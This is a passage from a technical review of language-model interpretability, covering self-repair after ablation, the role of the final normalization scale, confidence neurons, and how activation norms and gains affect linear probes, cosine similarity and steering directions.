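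Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the general formula. If S and S′ are the normalization scales before and after the ablation, and ΔA is the change in the component's attribution, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔA.

In the example, S/S′ is 1.118. The first term is +0.071 and the second is −0.224, for a total of −0.153. The first term counts as repair whenever the ablation shortens the final vector and the original logit is positive. Ablations usually shorten the vector, because a component's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the sum of the other components' outputs.

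Both studies use "direct effect" to mean the attribution at the original scale. The true direct effect in the example is 0.153, and a researcher starting from that figure would find no repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs after ablating one attention head instead of a whole layer, and on ordinary text instead of a single task. They used models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, and ran most of them on 1 million tokens of the Pile. They ablated each head separately by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributed 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.2, they counted the other 0.3 as self-repair.

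A head typically matters on few tokens, so the measurements were averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in all the model families. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the last layer's heads. Even these heads showed some self-repair, so normalization must have caused it.

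To separate the causes of self-repair, they measured how much each later head and MLP changed its contribution with the final normalization scale held at its original value. They attributed the rest of the self-repair to the change in that scale. By this measure, normalization restored about 30 percent of an ablated head's contribution, averaged over many layers.

This is a share of the head's contribution, although the paper also describes it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares can differ a lot. For the head that contributed 0.5 and had 0.3 restored, 30 percent of the contribution is 0.15, which is 50 percent of the self-repair.

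The averaging makes the figure even less certain. The shares for individual tokens included extreme values, so Rushing and Nanda limited each one to between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose normalization restored 200 percent of the contribution on three tokens out of ten and added 80 percent to the loss on the other seven. The true average would be 4 percent, but the limit would raise it to 30 percent. They acknowledge the problem and treat the estimate as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

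A very small change of scale can produce an effect of this size. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributed 0.5, a ratio S/S′ of 1.01 restores 0.145, or 29 percent of the head's contribution. Most of this increase hardly affects the prediction, because rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens.

Self-repair also varied so widely between tokens that no single percentage describes it well. Even for one head, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head.

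### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The type of ablation affects how much the final vector shrinks. Zero ablation removes a head's entire output. Mean ablation keeps the part that is present on every input, and resample ablation keeps that part but adds unrelated content from another input.

For example, suppose the first entry of the final vector holds content common to all inputs, the second content specific to this input, and the third content specific to another input. The other components wrote (95, 30, 0) and the head wrote (5, 5, 0), so the vector is (100, 35, 0) and its length is 105.9.

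| Ablation | Head's new output | Final vector | Length | Increase in the remaining scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | (95, 30, 0) | 99.6 | 6.3% |
| Mean | (5, 0, 0) | (100, 30, 0) | 104.4 | 1.5% |
| Resample | (5, 0, 5) | (100, 30, 5) | 104.5 | 1.4% |

Rushing and Nanda found the same order in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head contributed most, the final scale shrank 100 percent of the time with zero ablation, 98.75 percent with mean ablation and 90.66 percent with resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token. The order didn't hold for one head in GPT-2 Small, where all three methods had similar effects on the scale.

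Freezing the normalization scale removes this difference, and Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing it or avoiding zero ablation. Resample ablation has the advantage of substituting only outputs that occur naturally, but a single replacement may happen to contain relevant content, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects of 15 replacements.

The methods also remove different amounts of the signal under study, even if the scale is frozen. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures this on an axis where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On a true statement, replacing the activation with 2 gives 0, and replacing it with an average of 2.5 gives +0.5. Zero ablation gives −2, a stronger "false" signal than the −1 of a normal false statement. A large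 response to zero ablation may therefore be a response to this reversed signal.

### Neurons that act through the final scale

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the final normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies such neurons in the last MLP layer. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons because they change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

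These neurons write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions. Writing there has little direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the final vector, so normalization shrinks the components in all other directions. Suppose the unembedding uses only the first two entries of a vector. Changing (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 5) increases the length from 5 to 7.07, so normalization multiplies every logit by 0.71. A token that led the runner-up by 3 logits then leads by 2.1. It is still the most probable token, but its odds against the runner-up fall from 20 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

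Direct logit attribution attributes almost no effect to confidence neurons. Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and recorded the change in loss, first with the final normalization scale recomputed and then with it frozen. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but removed a substantial part of the effect for six confidence neurons. The share of the effect that depended on the scale was about 80 percent for confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models.

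One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident when text repeats. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent on artificially repeated passages and up to 20 percent on natural repetitions. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

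Attention heads that detect repetition help activate this neuron. If an experimenter ablates one of these heads, the neuron becomes less active, the final vector gets shorter and the logits rise. Under Rushing and Nanda's calculation, this rise would count as an effect of normalization, even though it depends on a later component's response to the ablation. Their 30 percent may therefore include some responses by later components. But they also found significant restoration when they froze every later component and let only the scale change.

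Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism in their LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium. They identified the same top three confidence neurons in the original model, the LayerNorm-free model and a control with ordinary fine-tuning, then set each neuron's activation to its average. The loss changed clearly in the original, much less in the control and not at all in the LayerNorm-free model. The smaller change in the control shows that fine-tuning alone had weakened the neurons.

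This result is good evidence that the three neurons have no other important route to the output. Once the final scale is constant, a neuron that writes only to the unembedding's null space can't affect the logits. The LayerNorm-free model was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Losing these neurons' effect could have contributed, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too.

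The evidence from newer models is less complete. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for confidence neurons in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using only the weights, and found nearly the same ones before and after post-training. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found candidate confidence neurons in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. In Llama 3 8B, the candidates had smaller output weights than other neurons, so they would need high activations to lengthen the final vector much.

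Tighidet and colleagues gave the models prompts that stated a falsehood and then asked for the same fact. Setting 12 of these neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average values changed the source of its answers more often than doing the same to nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5 percent switched to copying the falsehood, compared with 0.3 percent for the random sets. The models always chose the most probable token, and a change of scale alone hardly ever changes that choice, so the neurons probably also influenced these answers in some other way. Neither study measured how much of the effect depends on the final scale.

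### What later components restore

Later components restore part of many ablated contributions, even without the effect of normalization. Some do so because they stop opposing the ablated component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons could account for much of it. In Llama 7B, the neuron that responded most to the ablation of one late head restored at least 10 percent of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases.

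The most responsive of 11,008 neurons would show some increase by chance, but the top neurons had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The responsive neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and many others made small changes that partly cancelled out.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components that seem to repair an ablation follow the same rule with or without it. The experiments used true-or-false questions on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. If a direction contributes −2 at full signal and 0 at no signal, ablation raises its contribution by 2, which looks like repair even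 though the direction has only stopped opposing the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage.

Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses examined in that study. This is compatible with the much higher estimate from Rushing and Nanda because switching one or two neurons between their natural values hardly changes the length of the final vector. The study also scored the difference between the logits of the answer words, and rescaling changes that difference less than it changes a single logit.

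Some later heads also take over a task. When a prompt names two people and then repeats one name, certain heads in GPT-2 Small copy the other name into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that a backup head's contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main copying heads were ablated. Rescaling alone could explain this increase only if the ablation shrank the final vector to a third of its length. Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads act when the task still appears unfinished. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally receive, the backup heads copied names too.

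Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same task to divide self-repair into its parts. Their score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. After they zero-ablated the copying heads,

fall in score = D − R − B − N.

D is the ablated heads' original contribution, R is the reduction in opposition from a group of copy-suppression heads, B is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the new final normalization scale. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, R, B and N together restored 0.97 logits. R was 0.32 and B was 0.51, so N was about 0.14, or 14 percent of the repair. N never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the loss after about 140 heads were ablated.

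They also compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The table compares the smallest and largest.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Restored by reduced opposition | About 0.37 | About 0.05 |
| Restored by other components and normalization | About 0.18 | About 0.07 |
| Final change in score | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The 410M model restored more than it lost, while the 12B model restored only about a quarter of its loss. One reason is that the copy-suppression heads in the 12B model normally subtract only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the 410M model, so less can be recovered when they stop suppressing. Other attention heads also responded much more weakly in the 12B model.

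This kind of repair also occurs without zero ablation. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia 410M at 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor conversion, the heads lost 1.70 logits of their contribution but the score fell by only 0.54. Repair also declined with model size in the OPT family. This decline may not extend to other tasks, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recovered about 70 percent of the loss when McGrath and colleagues ablated whole middle layers on factual prompts.

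## What probes read from raw and normalized activations

Probing leaves the model unchanged, but activation norms can still affect what a probe learns. Conclusions about what a probe can decode mostly hold when researchers rescale the activations, while conclusions about the probe's direction, the similarity of two activations or the causes of behaviour are less secure.

### How length enters the score

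A linear probe gives an activation h the score

w · h + b = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ + b,

where w is the probe's weight vector, b is its bias and θ is the angle between w and h. Doubling the length of h doubles the first term but not the bias, so it can change the answer. If w · h is 4 and b is −5, the score is −1, but with h twice as long it is +3.

Some researchers standardize activations before training a probe, subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This shifts and rescales every activation in the same way, so a probe on raw activations can produce the same outputs with a different w and b. By contrast, scaling activations to unit length divides each one by its own length, which no fixed weights can do.

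Suppose true and false statements produced activations that point the same way but have lengths of 100 and 200. A probe trained on the raw activations would separate them perfectly, while one trained on activations scaled to unit length would do no better than chance. In a pre-norm model, the next sublayer couldn't distinguish them either, so probing unit-length activations better shows what that sublayer can use.

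Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, standardized activations because the variances of individual dimensions differed substantially between layers. They note that most earlier studies trained probes on raw activations. Unequal variances can make a probe harder to train at some layers than at others, so a dip in accuracy may reflect poor training instead of missing information. Standardizing does not change whether a linear boundary between two classes exists, but it can change whether training finds it.

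### Averages over tokens

Many probes classify a whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest version, which scores the activation at each token with the same weights and averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ.

Averaging a linear probe's scores across tokens gives the same result as averaging the activations first, so vectors with larger norms count for more. Take a ten-token prompt with GPT-2's typical norms, about 3,000 at the first token and 87 at each of the others. If all ten vectors point the same way, the first contributes 3,000 of the total 3,783, or 79 percent. If the vectors were scaled to unit length, it would contribute 10 percent.

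If the prompts are equally long, the probe's bias can cancel the first token's nearly constant contribution. Otherwise the score depends partly on prompt length, as averaged steering vectors do. Standardizing the vector after averaging doesn't restore the influence of vectors with small norms.

The size of this problem depends on which tokens the probe uses. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the norm was 8 percent of the mean at the last prompt token and 140 percent over all prompt tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 7 and 479 percent. Differences in norm therefore matter little for a probe that uses only the last prompt token in these models, but they can matter a great deal for one that averages over the prompt.

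Averaging can also fail for reasons unrelated to norms. The averaged linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks when the request was a small part of a very long prompt. Several of their better probes took a maximum over tokens or short windows, which prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting the signal. But a maximum over raw scores can also favour activations with large norms. In their formula, the probe's MLP has no bias terms, so doubling a token's activation doubles its score. Scaling the activations to a common norm first would remove this effect.

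### Truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment without length

Aparin and Gaintseva tested how much probes depend on activation length. They trained one probe on raw activations, one on unit-length activations and one on the norm alone, using the same seven models and four datasets from their steering experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models, where chance is about 50.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: raw | Unit length | Norm only | Gemma 2 9B: raw | Unit length | Norm only |
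|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 48.8 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5 | 88.4 | 47.9 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes scored within 0.9 points of each other, and the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Norm-only probes scored between 45 and 58 percent.

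Gemma provides the strongest evidence because its last-token norms vary widely, yet its raw and unit-length probes agreed. In the other models, last-token norms are so similar that dividing by them changes little. If the probes used the last prompt token, as the steering directions did, we would expect those models' raw and unit-length results to match whether or not length carried information. Gemma's accuracies were lower than those of the other models, but scaling to unit length did not raise them, so uneven length probably does not explain the gap.

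These results are good evidence that length carries little linearly readable information about these concepts. A norm-only linear probe can only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made some vectors unusually long and others unusually short. The results also don't extend to every property. In GPT-2, for example, the norm alone would identify the first token almost perfectly.

### Syntax before and after LayerNorm

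Grammar is a harder test, because the usual probe compares two tokens that have different normalization scales. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, used structural probes, a method from 2019. The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activation into a space of 64 dimensions. Training adjusts B so that

‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of links between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. Connecting the words with the shortest possible set of links then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of true links it contains.

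As Vigneaux and colleagues explain, the bias β cancels in the difference xᵢ − xⱼ, and B can absorb the other linear parts of LayerNorm. Only the division by each token's own standard deviation remains. If two words both have a value of 2 along some direction, the raw distance between them along it is zero. If their standard deviations are 1 and 2, their normalized values are 2 and 1, and the distance becomes 1.

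One study trained probes on activations from the smallest GPT-2 model, taken before and after LayerNorm at points throughout the model. The best probe on raw activations scored 0.7755 and the best on normalized activations scored 0.7741, a difference of about 47 of the 33,686 links in the evaluation set. Averaged over all the points, probes on normalized activations scored 0.005 lower, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the residual norm grows sharply.

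Conclusions about how well GPT-2 represents syntax, and at roughly what depth, therefore hardly depend on the choice between raw and normalized activations. The results for the deepest layers are less clear because the study trained only one probe per point, with the same initial learning rate everywhere. The larger gap in those layers could come from training on vectors with very large norms rather than from a difference in information. Repeating those probes with several learning rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

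### When a penalty hides the information

Researchers often penalize large weights to stop a probe from fitting noise. Ridge regression, for example, minimizes

average squared error + λ‖w‖².

If activation norms grow tenfold, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which makes the L2 penalty a hundred times smaller. A fixed penalty coefficient λ therefore constrains the probe more at layers where activations have smaller norms.

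For a single direction along which activations have variance v, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized weight by v/(v + λ). If λ equals v at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, the weight there is half its unpenalized size. The residual norm is 4.9 times as large at layer 41. If the standard deviation along the direction grows in proportion to the norm, the variance at layer 41 is 24 times as large, and the weight keeps 96 percent of its unpenalized size. A property could then seem easier to decode at layer 41 only because the same penalty shrinks the weight less.

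Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they probed Qwen3-4B in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*. The model had to count a target letter in a sequence of 256 letters, and ridge probes predicted the count from the last prompt token. At each layer, they set λ to a multiple of the largest variance along any direction. They tried 34 multiples, including zero, and chose the layer and multiple on separate validation prompts. The best probe used the output of the first transformer block, with λ set to one ten-millionth of the largest variance. On new prompts, its prediction rounded to the correct count 66.6 percent of the time.

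The largest variance is an imperfect unit because it may lie along a direction unrelated to counting. Searching a wide range of multiples at every layer makes this less important.

Shaffy and colleagues then varied the penalty at that layer. The shortest weight vectors that reached 50 percent accuracy had an average length of 1,202, and those that reached 60 percent averaged 1,542. Accuracy peaked at 67.1 percent with a length of 2,341. Without any penalty, the length rose to 3,440 and accuracy fell to 63.3 percent, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

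The weight vector has to be long because activations for neighbouring counts are close together, but the probe's predictions for them must differ by 1. With a length of 2,341, moving only 0.0004 along the probe's direction changes the prediction by 1. A researcher who used a much stronger penalty would conclude that the count was poorly encoded, although the same activations support much better predictions. These lengths apply only to this layer, since they depend on the scale of its activations.

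Normalization can also make a number harder to read by changing the spacing between its values. In a simplified model that Shaffy and colleagues analyse, each counted item adds the same vector C to a starting vector A. Raw activations for successive counts are then evenly spaced. If C is perpendicular to A and ω times as long, normalization moves the activation for a count of n to an angle of arctan(ωn) from A. A linear probe that is accurate for small counts then predicts

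n/√(1 + ω²n²).

With ω = 0.01, the probe predicts 70.7 for a count of 100. With ω = 0.001, it predicts 99.5, which rounds to the correct answer, but its weight vector must be ten times as long. Normalization preserves the information in both cases, so the poor prediction at ω = 0.01 reflects the limits of a linear probe. If C pointed along A, however, the count would change only the activation's length, and normalization would erase the count.

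### Cosine similarity and outlier dimensions

Researchers also compare activations without training a probe, usually by cosine similarity. This measure ignores the activations' lengths, but a few large entries can still determine the result. Suppose two activations have 768 entries each, the first entry is 100 in both, and the rest are unrelated values of +1 or −1. Their cosine similarity is about 10,000/(10,000 + 767), or 0.93, even though the other 767 entries are unrelated. A trained probe can give the large entry a weight near zero, but cosine similarity has no weights to adjust.

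In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed how common this was in language models of the time. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine. They then removed the largest contributor and checked how well the remaining dimensions explained the original similarities. For comparison, they included Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

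| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one dimension | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |

Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few outlier dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, are most of the reason late layers appear to place all words in a narrow cone and represent meaning poorly. When the top three dimensions were removed in GPT-2, the rest explained only 23 percent of the variation in the original cosine similarities. After each dimension was standardized, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and late layers no longer looked much worse than early ones, so earlier researchers' conclusion that these layers represent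 meaning poorly does not hold.

They also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. They zeroed each dimension by setting its gain and bias in a normalization layer to zero. These apply after the division, so the other entries kept their size. The test therefore measures how the content of an outlier dimension affects predictions, but not how the dimension affects the normalization scale, and that effect is large for massive activations.

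The problem can persist when probes read normalized activations. RMSNorm's division leaves the cosine between two vectors unchanged, but its gain can change the cosine by shrinking some entries more than others. LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also change it. Researchers who report cosine similarities should therefore state whether they applied the gain. The problem also occurs in newer models. For example, Reblitz-Richardson found nearly parallel random directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

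### Equal accuracy, different directions

Two probes can be about equally accurate and have quite different weight vectors. Kazei trained two probes to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B was about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly, one on activations from before the final RMSNorm and one on activations from after it. Accuracy was 88.9 percent before normalization and 89.4 percent after it, a difference of about three questions out of 549, but the cosine between the two weight vectors was only 0.49.

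The gain may explain much of this difference. A probe with weights w on the normalized activation g ⊙ h/s, where g is the gain and s the scale, computes

w · (g ⊙ h)/s = (g ⊙ w) · h/s.

The equivalent weights on the raw activation are therefore g ⊙ w. If the gain is (1, 3) and the normalized weights are (1, 1), the raw weights are (1, 3), although both describe the same classifier. Kazei standardized each dimension before training the probes, which cancels the gain, and the activation norms varied by only about 13 percent, so the two probes received nearly the same data. Multiplying one weight vector by the gain before comparing it with the other would show how much of the difference remains.

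Cosines as low as 0.49 also occur between other directions of this kind. With normalized activations throughout, a probe trained only on questions about events after the model's training data ended had a cosine of 0.33 with the probe trained on all the questions. The difference between the average activations for refusals and wrong answers had a cosine of 0.45 with that probe's weights. Calling any of these vectors "the refusal direction" is therefore risky, even though each distinguishes refusals from wrong answers.

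Kazei also added each of the two probe directions to the stream just before the final normalization, scaled to 0.9 times the stream's norm. The direction from normalized activations changed the first word to a typical refusal opening in 92 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the direction from raw activations. The added vectors had the same length, so relative strength does not explain the gap.

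Part of the reason may be that converting from the normalized space to the raw one multiplies a probe's weights by the gain but divides an added vector by it. With a gain of (1, 3), shifting the normalized activation along (1, 1) requires adding a vector along (1, 1/3) to the raw activation, if the scale stays fixed. The raw weights that read the normalized activation along (1, 1) are (1, 3), which have a cosine of only 0.6 with that vector. Even a perfect probe of the raw stream would therefore not give the right vector to add.

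The library Kazei used makes it easy to mix the two kinds of activation by accident. It returns raw residual vectors for every layer except the last, where it returns the vector after the final normalization. A plot of accuracy by layer can therefore jump at the last layer just because the format changed. Kazei's refusal probe did peak at the last layer, but its accuracy there was almost the same on the raw vectors, so the peak is not an artifact of the normalization.

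A probe may also decode a property that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases where a probe could identify what an image showed but the vision-language model answered the question about it wrongly. Kazei trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether an answer would be correct, but predictions from features of the question alone were 80.0 percent accurate. Adding the probe's direction and subtracting it had similar effects, which depended mainly on the vector's length.
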